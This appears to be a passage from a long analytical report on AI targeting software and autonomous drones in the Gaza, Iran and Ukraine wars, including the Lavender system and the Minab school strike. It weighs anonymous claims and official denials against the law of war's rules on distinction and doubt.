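For approval to be a real check, a reviewer needs both enough time and something to examine. Holbrook and colleagues' participants could study the final image for as long as they liked, but the symbol they needed had disappeared. Someone reviewing a strike needs independent evidence, such as a live video feed to compare with telephone data, and the training to interpret it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) adds that overseers must know enough about the system, understand what their interventions will do, and keep control over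 their own actions.

The reviewer must also have the authority to refuse. The experiments provide little evidence about this, because participants could reject advice without having to explain to a commander why a target had escaped. Kahn and colleagues point out that an armed force could also order its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with the organisation, and training individual operators to be sceptical would not fix it.

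Governments could check for these conditions before they buy a system. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the Pentagon has extensive guidance on responsible AI, but its software acquisition process has no fixed mechanism to verify that human oversight is technically enabled before a programme leaves the planning phase. Armed forces could also test reviewers on the job. Airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Similarly, a targeting staff could add known false targets to its queue in exercises and count how many its reviewers approve.

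## Targeting advice in war: Gaza and Iran

Since 2023 Israel and the United States have used decision-support systems to plan thousands of strikes, with people approving the targets. Neither government has published the systems' error rates. Most of the detailed claims about the systems come from anonymous officers and officials, and most of the denials from the armed forces and companies involved.

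### Buildings and people in Gaza

Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to bomb. The Israeli military confirmed its existence on its website in November 2023, describing it as a way to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said in an interview that year that the system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 Gaza war, whereas analysts had once found 50 a year. Claims that people do little to check its output have weaker support. The Conversation cites a report in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, in which an unnamed former intelligence officer called the system "a mass assassination factory".

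In April 2024, +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, an AI system that marks people as potential targets. Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers, all of whom had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets in the war, according to Common Dreams. The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with the people in its training data. Those data included some civil defence workers, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation. People with high scores were added to a list of potential targets, which at one point held as many as 37,000 names. Another system, called Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when someone on the list went home.

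The officers also said that early in the war the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring anyone to examine the underlying intelligence. One said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). They did this knowing that the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

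All these figures come from anonymous sources. Fortune could not verify them, and Dawn reported that John Kirby, then a White House spokesman, said the US government had not verified them either. In GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, Abraham says that some sources in the Israeli security forces are whistleblowers, while others talk openly because they think everything the army does in this war is justified. Officers in the second group have no obvious reason to make the army look worse than it is, but Abraham did not say how many of the six belonged to it.

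The Israeli military denies the central claim. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that its information systems are merely tools for analysts. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes another reply that called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups. The military also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It has not released records that would let outsiders check these statements.

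Both accounts describe software that combines intelligence about individuals for analysts to use. They differ on whether the software scores people and whether the analysts check its output. If it scores people by their resemblance to known militants, it performs threat classification, even if its owner calls it a database. There could also have been a directive to examine every target that officers ignored. The experiments described earlier, in which Israeli personnel distrusted targeting software, are harder to reconcile with the claim that officers approved targets without real checks. But participants in the experiments were free to reject the software's advice, and officers whose superiors had already approved the whole list may not have felt free to do so.

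### What a 10% error rate would mean

If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender would have marked 3,700 people who were not militants. That figure is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

"90% accurate" must mean that 10% of the people Lavender marked were marked wrongly. It can't mean that the system wrongly marked 10% of all civilians, because Gaza had more than a million adults. That error rate would have marked about 100,000 civilians, nearly three times as many people as were on the whole list. The accuracy figure also doesn't measure how many militants the system missed.

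According to +972, the figure came from a manual check of several hundred names. If the sample was 300, the true rate could by chance alone be anywhere from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people. The checkers also had to decide who counted as a militant, and the officers said that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group. The rate could also have changed later, for instance if commanders lowered the score needed to get on the list. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that anyone corrected the model while it was in use.

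A review that only confirms the target is a man would reveal the mistake if Lavender had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a male civil defence worker or a man using a telephone that once belonged to a militant. At 20 seconds a name, one person could review the entire list in about 206 hours. At half an hour a name, the list would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for 100 analysts. A large intelligence service could have managed that, and could have done much of it before anyone located the targets, so if the reports are accurate, the short reviews were largely a choice.

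Even a perfect target list would not have prevented most of the civilian deaths in strikes on homes. The officers told +972 that the army had been willing to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant. Suppose that ten strikes each kill the person on the list and five relatives. If one of the ten targets is a mistake, 51 of the 60 dead are civilians, compared with 50 if the list is perfect. In this example, commanders' decision to bomb people at home causes far more civilian deaths than the classifier's errors.

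Later investigations have focused more on those decisions than on Lavender. In December 2024 the New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. It also reported that officers often estimated the number of civilians in a building from phone use in the wider neighbourhood. The Israeli military acknowledged that it had changed its rules but said its forces had acted lawfully.

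In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that named more than 47,000 militants. By May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths. On those figures, named militants made up about 17% of the dead. The military said the figures were wrong. The share of fighters could well be higher, because Israel had not identified every fighter it killed. This evidence comes from a document rather than an officer's memory, but it covers deaths from shelling, gunfire and every kind of air strike, so it cannot show what targeting software contributed.

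### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017, initially to pick out objects in drone video. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. The data-analysis company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System. It combines satellite pictures, radar, reports from human sources and other data in one program (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The US military used Maven to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024, according to RTÉ.

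A newly discovered target, such as a mobile missile launcher, might pass through the system as follows. Computer vision marks a possible launcher in an image, and an analyst confirms or rejects it. The system shows the launcher on a map alongside other intelligence about the area, and a language model summarises relevant documents. The system can then suggest a priority for the target and ways to attack it, taking account of fuel and munitions. Officers choose an option by clicking and dragging, and a commander approves the strike.

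Fixed sites usually go through a different process. Albergotti, relying mostly on unnamed former officials, reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that the United States has compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, so the commander may consider striking a listed building that no software has re-examined.

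Albergotti writes that Maven condenses "hours or days of work into minutes". Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in a 2024 study that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could match the output of a targeting operation from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps also hoped to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would leave 72 seconds for each decision if 20 people shared the work.

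These figures measure output. Analysts in this same corps recognised tanks better than Maven's algorithms did, and nobody has published a comparison of the targets that the 20 people and the 2,000 people chose. "Hours into minutes" could mean that officers no longer have to copy coordinates from one program to another, which does no harm, or that they spend less time asking whether the intelligence is right, which may do a great deal.

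### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first day's strikes averaged one target every 86 seconds or less, though planners had chosen many of the targets long before.

The claim that AI played a large part in the war on Iran is better supported than most. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said publicly in March that his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools".

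The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents, and says that language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. The accounts may differ partly because "suggested" could mean either finding new targets or sorting ones already on a list. Removing Claude from military systems became an issue because Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use the model. According to GZERO Media, military contractors said removal would take months, which suggests that the armed forces had come to depend on Claude but doesn't show for which tasks.

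### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, which is a school day there. O'Connor counts 156 deaths, including 120 children, while Iranian state media have reported as many as 182.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but several officials have come close. In March, unnamed officials told The New York Times (2026) that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Cooper told a congressional committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose". In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had hit the school and had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. *UN mission finds reasonable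 grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the mission asked American officials for information and got no response. The mission therefore had no access to the people who planned the strike.

Press reports have offered three explanations, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation, because part of the evidence is in satellite images that anyone can examine. In 2013 the school building and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard stood in one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). A play area was visible by 2017 and brightly painted walls by 2018, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website with photographs of its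 pupils (The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*).

A US government analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the systems holding the information did not communicate, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. Anonymous sources similarly told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but that its findings never reached the targeting database.

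The second explanation, that commanders ignored warnings, depends on three anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that intelligence was years out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war, Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. If this is right, the software gave a correct warning and people overrode it, which is the opposite of automation bias. It would help to know how many other targets carried the same alert. Ignoring the alerts was reckless if they were rare. But if most of a decades-old list carried them, they gave commanders little help in telling a school from a barracks, and heeding them all would have postponed much of the attack.

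Over-reliance on AI has the least evidence behind it. O'Connor says that media reports citing US officials listed it among the causes, but no public account identifies a moment when someone believed an AI system over other evidence. Albergotti's sources blame the people who maintained the target list. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* states that Maven generated the target but doesn't explain the basis for this claim. The two accounts may both be right, since Maven could have presented an old entry from the list as a recommended target. According to Samaa TV, investigators looked at whether Maven or language models had contributed, but nobody has published their conclusions.

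Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported. Both companies have an interest in avoiding blame, but Amodei's statement suggests that the maker of a model may be unable to find out how an armed force has used it, in which case it cannot vouch for how carefully officers check the model's output.

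The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing the findings of its investigation. Lawmakers say that the officer in charge submitted a report in April. Cohen's sources say that CENTCOM then restricted access to the material, and that the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. But a US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and attributed the delay to the need for further examination because the failures went back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump said that month, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not published the findings.

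### Fewer mistakes per strike, or more mistakes

Supporters of these systems can use Minab as an argument for more automation. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because software can take in far more information than the people who maintained the list. A program could compare old and new images of every target and search the internet for each address. An ordinary search would have found the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. RUSI argues more generally that machine learning could, in theory, combine intelligence into a more rigorous picture of a target and make analysts' decisions more accurate.

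Software could also improve estimates of civilian harm. A program with data showing that the building was a school and that the strike was planned for class hours on a Saturday would have predicted many children inside, a large improvement on guessing from telephone use in the neighbourhood. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces seldom ask for such features and that their AI tools therefore lack them. He also warned that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up existing errors, many of which start with an unchecked false assumption.

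Critics worry most about the volume of targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target and that mistakes will follow. He added that relying mainly on software to combine intelligence means a single design flaw can cause outsized problems. A program that treats every old entry as current endangers everyone living or studying in any building whose use has changed, many more people than an analyst endangers by misreading a photograph of one building.

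Both sides could be right. Suppose a force without such software strikes 100 targets a day and 2% of the strikes are mistakes. With the software, it strikes 1,000 a day and 1% are mistakes. The error rate has halved, but the number of wrongful strikes has risen from two a day to ten. A supporter might reply that the extra strikes save lives overall by ending the war sooner. The Iran war does not support that reply so far, since it was still going on nine months later. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

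The percentages in that example are invented, because nobody outside the armed forces knows the real ones. They can't be estimated from a single disaster, since people make the same kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA mistook it for a Yugoslav military supply office. CIA director George Tenet testified that databases still listed the embassy at its old address, and that an intelligence officer had doubted the target but failed to stop the strike. Accounts of Minab, 27 years later, also describe out-of-date records and a warning that had no effect.

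Counting the known mistakes would not give a reliable error rate either, because journalists and investigators mostly examine strikes that kill many civilians. The UN mission attributed two unlawful strikes to the United States, the one in Minab and one on a sports centre in Lamerd, which CENTCOM denies carrying out. Two out of 13,000 would be a very low rate, but if a missile hit an empty warehouse that the army had stopped using years earlier, probably nobody outside the military would notice.

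A fair comparison requires strikes planned with and without the software against similar targets, with equally old intelligence and similar urgency, and investigators have to examine both groups equally closely. Otherwise, they might blame the software for errors caused by haste on the opening day of a war. To distinguish reliably between error rates of 1% and 2%, they would need about 2,300 strikes in each group.

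Armed forces could partly answer this question without carrying out strikes. They could give the same few thousand old target files to two groups of planners, only one of which had the software. Reviewers who did not know which group had made each decision could then count the schools, clinics and abandoned buildings each group had approved as targets.

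## Drones and loitering munitions that choose their own targets

Some weapons search for a target after launch, so nobody has to find and approve one beforehand. It is hard to establish how often armed forces have used these weapons, partly because reports apply the word "autonomous" to three functions.

Many drones can stay pointed at a moving vehicle that an operator has marked on a screen, and some can complete the attack if the radio link fails. In both cases a person chose the vehicle. A drone that chooses from a class starts with only a description, such as "tank", and an area to search, and it may attack something that no person has seen. Only this last function makes a drone an autonomous weapon system as defined earlier. The Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone flies without a pilot, but it normally doesn't qualify because it flies to coordinates that people entered before launch.

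### An old and narrow case

The Harpy, the Israeli munition described earlier, is the clearest case of a fielded weapon that chooses its own targets from a class. Its maker advertises this ability, and Israel has sold the weapon to countries including China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

The Harpy's class of targets is unusually narrow. Few civilian devices transmit like an air-defence radar, and such a radar is a military objective by nature, so selecting targets takes much less judgement than it would for a weapon that searches for vehicles or people. But the radar's signal doesn't show whether civilians are nearby, and it may not show which side owns the radar, since opposing armies sometimes use the same model. People have to address both problems before launch by choosing where and when the Harpy may search.

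Little public evidence exists about how the Harpy has performed in combat. Its better-known successor, the Harop, carries a camera through which an operator can choose a target or call off the attack, so a video of a Harop hitting a missile launcher does not show whether the munition or an operator chose the target.

### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

Many people believe that a drone first hunted down people by itself in Libya in 2020. The belief comes from a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts, which describes an offensive by forces of the UN-recognised government against those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. As quoted in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that retreating troops and convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small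 Turkish attack drone with four rotors. The panel added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

The word "or" leaves unclear which weapons carried out the attacks. "Remotely engaged" could even suggest that an operator was involved, and a drone that needs no data link might only be finishing an attack on a target that a person had chosen. The panel credited the weapons with a "fire, forget and find" capability, which sounds more like searching for a target, but having that capability doesn't prove that they used it. KPBS (2021) noted that people can fly the Kargu-2 manually or let it operate autonomously.

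The press went further than the panel. The headline of Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* ended "with no human input". The panel wrote that Haftar's forces suffered significant casualties, but it did not attribute any particular death to the Kargu-2. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) made the same point soon after the story broke. According to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, the manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, but its denial means that even the capability is in dispute. Nobody has publicly identified a strike in Libya in which a Kargu-2 selected the target.

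### Jamming and the last stretch of an attack

Most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns drones that keep tracking a target and complete an attack. Both armies rely on small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot most needs it. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and a delay of two or three seconds makes a moving vehicle hard to hit.

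Software on the drone can solve much of this problem. The pilot finds and confirms a target, and the drone then flies the final approach by itself. This is the main use of AI described in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told AP that AI was "about our survival".

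CSIS reports that this guidance raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Kirichenko (2025) gives a similar figure for drones with AI but a much higher one for drones without it. The average number of drones needed per hit is one divided by the success rate.

| Source | Success without AI guidance | Success with it | Drones per hit without it | Drones per hit with it |
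|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | 5–10 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | about 80% | 2–3.3 | about 1.3 |

The difference may come from the pilots' skill. CSIS also reports that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30–50%. If skill explains the difference, AI guidance helps novices far more than experts.

None of these figures comes from a published count of launches and hits. Several of CSIS's interviewees agreed on the 70–80% figure, but some worked for companies that sell the technology. It is unclear whether the figure includes drones that crashed or went off course before the software took over. A "hit" can mean landing within a reasonable distance of the target, which may not be close enough to destroy a tank.

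A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years was less impressed, calling the technology "raw" in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The manufacturer said the drones had trouble following moving targets. In one video from early 2024, a Russian Lancet munition locked onto an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. This shows that even a weapon that only holds a target chosen by a person can hit something nobody chose.

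Besides using software to counter jamming, both sides have turned to drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which jamming cannot affect. The fibre keeps the pilot in control until impact, but it also has drawbacks.

### How many are in use

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the armed forces wanted at least half of the drones they bought in 2025, or about a million, to have AI guidance. Ukraine had not announced such a target, and in June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

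Use has grown since then. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (July 2026) describes autonomous attack drones battering Russian supply lines. But neither government has published how many AI-guided drones it has in service, or how many of them are allowed to choose a target.

Most recent accounts agree that fully autonomous drones are still rare. In September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that Ukraine and Russia had both deployed semi-autonomous drones, and that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous ones was plausible within a few years. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on more than a dozen interviews to reach the conclusion in its title, but one interviewee, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by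 "Walrus", said both sides already had the capability and did not use it widely. In October, Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy had warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

### Claims that a drone chose its target

The best-known Russian candidate is the V2U. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, examined recovered parts and said the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets", according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The parts included a camera and a small computer module made by the American company Nvidia. The Institute for the Study of War relayed reports from May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones of this kind a day, in test groups of two to six, and that they did not need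 an operator to authorise the final strike.

A camera and a fast processor show that a drone could run recognition software, but not which software it ran, how well the software worked, or whether anyone had switched on target selection for that flight. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says the drone's abilities depend on how well its makers trained the models. Copies of the software or flight records from a wreck could show much more, but HUR has not published any that outsiders could test.

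Reports about Russia's upgraded Shahed drone show how claims of autonomy can grow. HUR's technical analysis of a downed drone, given to the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, referred to "potential" AI capabilities (*Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*). Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reported that a Ukrainian military official called the same model a "digital predator" that identifies targets by itself. By 2026, Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* was describing Russian swarms that carry out strikes "without any human involvement". Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press, more cautiously, that Russian operators still decide what the target is and the drone then pursues it.

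The most serious allegation of attacks on people concerns the V2U. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, states that V2Us have attacked groups of people, including at markets. If they did, there are at least three possible causes: the software chose the people, mistook something near them for a military vehicle, or flew the drone to a place its operators had picked. The entry does not include enough evidence to show which of these occurred.

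Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer on the Ukrainian side, has described a test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 in which ten drones reportedly cut their radio links, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the final decision. His account became public only in June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). It is more specific than anything the UN panel wrote about Libya, since it gives a place, an approximate date and a number of drones. But it comes from someone in the drone business, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

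Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine also prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. A literal reading of that rule would ban the final-approach guidance that Ukrainian forces openly use, so the rule may apply to choosing a target rather than guiding a weapon to it.

Video is unlikely to resolve such cases. It can show that a drone hit a truck, and a box drawn around the truck suggests software was tracking it. But the box looks the same whether a pilot or a program put it there. If video reached a pilot's screen, the link was working for at least part of the flight, so the pilot could have chosen the target. An attack with no link may leave neither video nor an operator's log. Armies also tend to publish footage of their hits and not their misses, which makes online footage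 useless for estimating error rates.

### Interceptor drones

Ukraine also uses drones to shoot down drones. Sensors on the ground must first find the attacking drone. Radar gives its position and speed, although a small drone flying low produces a weak echo. Microphones can pick up its engine, and a computer can estimate its course by comparing the sound from several microphones. Ukraine combines readings from Zvook, an acoustic system, with its other reconnaissance in one digital picture of the battlefield.

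A crew receives the track, launches an interceptor drone and flies it towards the attacker. Once the interceptor's camera has found the attacker, software on some models can lock on and steer the interceptor the rest of the way. Detection, tracking and pursuit may therefore be largely automatic, while people still assign the target and launch the interceptor.

Manufacturers want to automate those steps too. Yaroslav Azhnyuk's company, The Fourth Law, plans sentry drones that would watch the sky over a trench, take off by themselves and destroy incoming FPV drones. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, says fully automatic interceptors do not exist yet, though some devices already have part of the technology. Azhnyuk, who sells the technology, predicted that there could be thousands of these interceptors by the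 end of 2026. No published figures show whether he was right.

Interceptor drones reportedly cost a few thousand dollars each, while a Shahed costs tens of thousands and a Patriot missile several million. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and succeeds 30% of the time, the defenders spend $10,000 on average for each Shahed they stop. Doubling the success rate through better software would halve that. Automation would also help on nights when hundreds of drones arrive, because a pilot can fly only one interceptor at a time.

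The objections to automatic interceptors, like those to the guns and missiles that defend ships, are weaker than the objections to weapons that attack targets on the ground, because a false alarm seldom kills anyone. Ukraine also closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, which makes it more likely that a detected aircraft is a real target. But Ukraine also hunts attack drones from helicopters and light propeller aircraft, whose crews fly in the same areas where interceptors search for targets. Wreckage can also fall on people below. A government that reopened its airspace would need much stricter limits on where automatic interceptors could fly.

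### Sudan and the Middle East

Both sides in Sudan's civil war have used drones heavily, and the strikes have killed many civilians. Operators guide most of the reported drones by video or send them to fixed coordinates. Neither method requires a drone to choose its own target, and no public investigation has shown that any drone in Sudan has done so.

People have also chosen the targets in most drone attacks in the Middle East. Iran and its allies have mainly fired drones that fly to set coordinates, and Israel's camera-guided munitions allow an operator to pick the target. Israel's Harpy is designed to choose its own targets, but the public record does not establish how often Israel has used it. The lack of evidence is only weak reassurance, because few investigators can reach the sites of these strikes and a drone working without a communications link leaves them little to find.

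### The military case and the risk of mistakes

The strongest military argument for letting drones choose their own targets is a shortage of people. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and a Russian drone unit called Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots. Walrus told Euromaidan Press that autonomy would let one operator strike several targets at once and let pilots work from further away. Even the simpler guidance helps with training, since soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

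It also saves money. The Fourth Law's guidance module costs about $50 to $100. If a $500 drone has a 15% success rate, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $100 module and raising the success rate to 75% would cut that to $800. Most of the reported gain, however, comes from drones that attack a target a person has picked, so it supports automating the last stretch of a flight but is little evidence of how well a drone would choose its own target.

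The limited evidence on how well drones choose targets is mixed. CSIS reports that recognition software can find targets an average of 1 km away in combat and can spot decoys that fool the human eye. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty and would soon match the best pilots. The 80% figure appears to be a confidence score rather than a measured accuracy.

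Attacking the wrong vehicle is a worse error for a drone than missing a target, because it may kill civilians or its own side's soldiers. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so recognising a T-72 does not show which army it belongs to. Software from the Ukrainian company ZIR System can identify infantry, trucks, civilian cars and minivans, but the problem is worse with ordinary cars and vans, because both armies drive them as well as civilians.

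Commanders can reduce the risk by limiting where a drone may search. Far behind Russian lines there are few Ukrainian vehicles to hit by mistake, but civilians still use the roads in occupied areas. If a fifth of the vans on a road were civilian and the drone could not tell them apart, a fifth of its attacks on vans would be on civilians, however well it aimed. A human pilot might not be able to tell either, but could follow the van for a while or leave it alone. McAuliffe worries that the pressure to deploy more autonomous drones will override such decisions.

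### Spread to armed groups

The ICRC says autonomous weapons are already a reality and expects them to spread to armed groups and criminal organisations. It does not cite a case in which such a group used a weapon that chose its own targets.

The forecast is worth taking seriously. Ukrainian companies build on open-source software, and their modules use cheap processors. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the computer modules found in Russian drones were consumer products, which it sells to students and start-ups but does not make available in Russia. If a country under heavy sanctions can get them, export controls will probably not keep them from a well-funded armed group.

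Encryption and a lack of footage could slow the spread. Ukrainian developers encrypt their software because an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks. Reliable recognition also needs large amounts of suitable footage, and an armed group is unlikely to have an archive like Ukraine's. But a group that does not care whom it kills does not need reliable recognition. It might only need software that recognizes broad classes such as "vehicle" or "person", which are among the easiest to learn.

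## What the law of war requires of a targeting decision

A machine's classification of a target, such as "tank" or "fighter", is evidence, and a person has to judge whether it is good enough to justify an attack. The law of war applies to that judgement, not to the classification itself. Lawyers disagree about how early the person may make the judgement and how much of it may be built into the weapon.

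Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds all states.

### Distinction and the rule on doubt

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Software may recognise a lorry by its shape, but the shape alone does not show whether the lorry meets either condition.

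People are even harder to classify. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting (Article 51(3)), and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight (Article 41). The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief keeps their protection if they act for personal gain but loses it if they are helping the enemy, and the two thefts could look identical to a sensor. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

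Under the Protocol, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one (Article 50(1)). A similar presumption protects objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools (Article 52(3)). The treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers these presumptions. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a reply to a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban, Schmitt (2013) argues that slight doubt is not enough and that the doubt must be sufficient to make a reasonable attacker in the same situation hesitate. In his view, this depends partly on the target's value, the danger to the attacker's own forces and the chance of another opportunity, so an attacker may accept more doubt in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area.

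This is close to the firing rule set out earlier, and Schmitt thinks software could in theory apply something like it. The weapon would estimate the probability that a person was a lawful target, raising the estimate if the person fired a missile and lowering it if the sensors indicated a child. Human operators would decide how much doubt should stop an attack and adjust that level to the circumstances. If they let the weapon attack despite an unreasonable level of doubt, the attacks would be indiscriminate and therefore illegal.

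The ICRC replies that nobody can reduce these judgements to numbers. Even if someone could, the numbers would have to be accurate. The classifier in the earlier town example flagged as many civilians as fighters. A reasonable attacker who knew this would hesitate over every alarm, but one who saw only a confidence score of 99% might not. The weapon would also need an "unknown" category, because anything it cannot identify counts as civilian. The radar network that Shaya tested had no such category.

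### Proportionality

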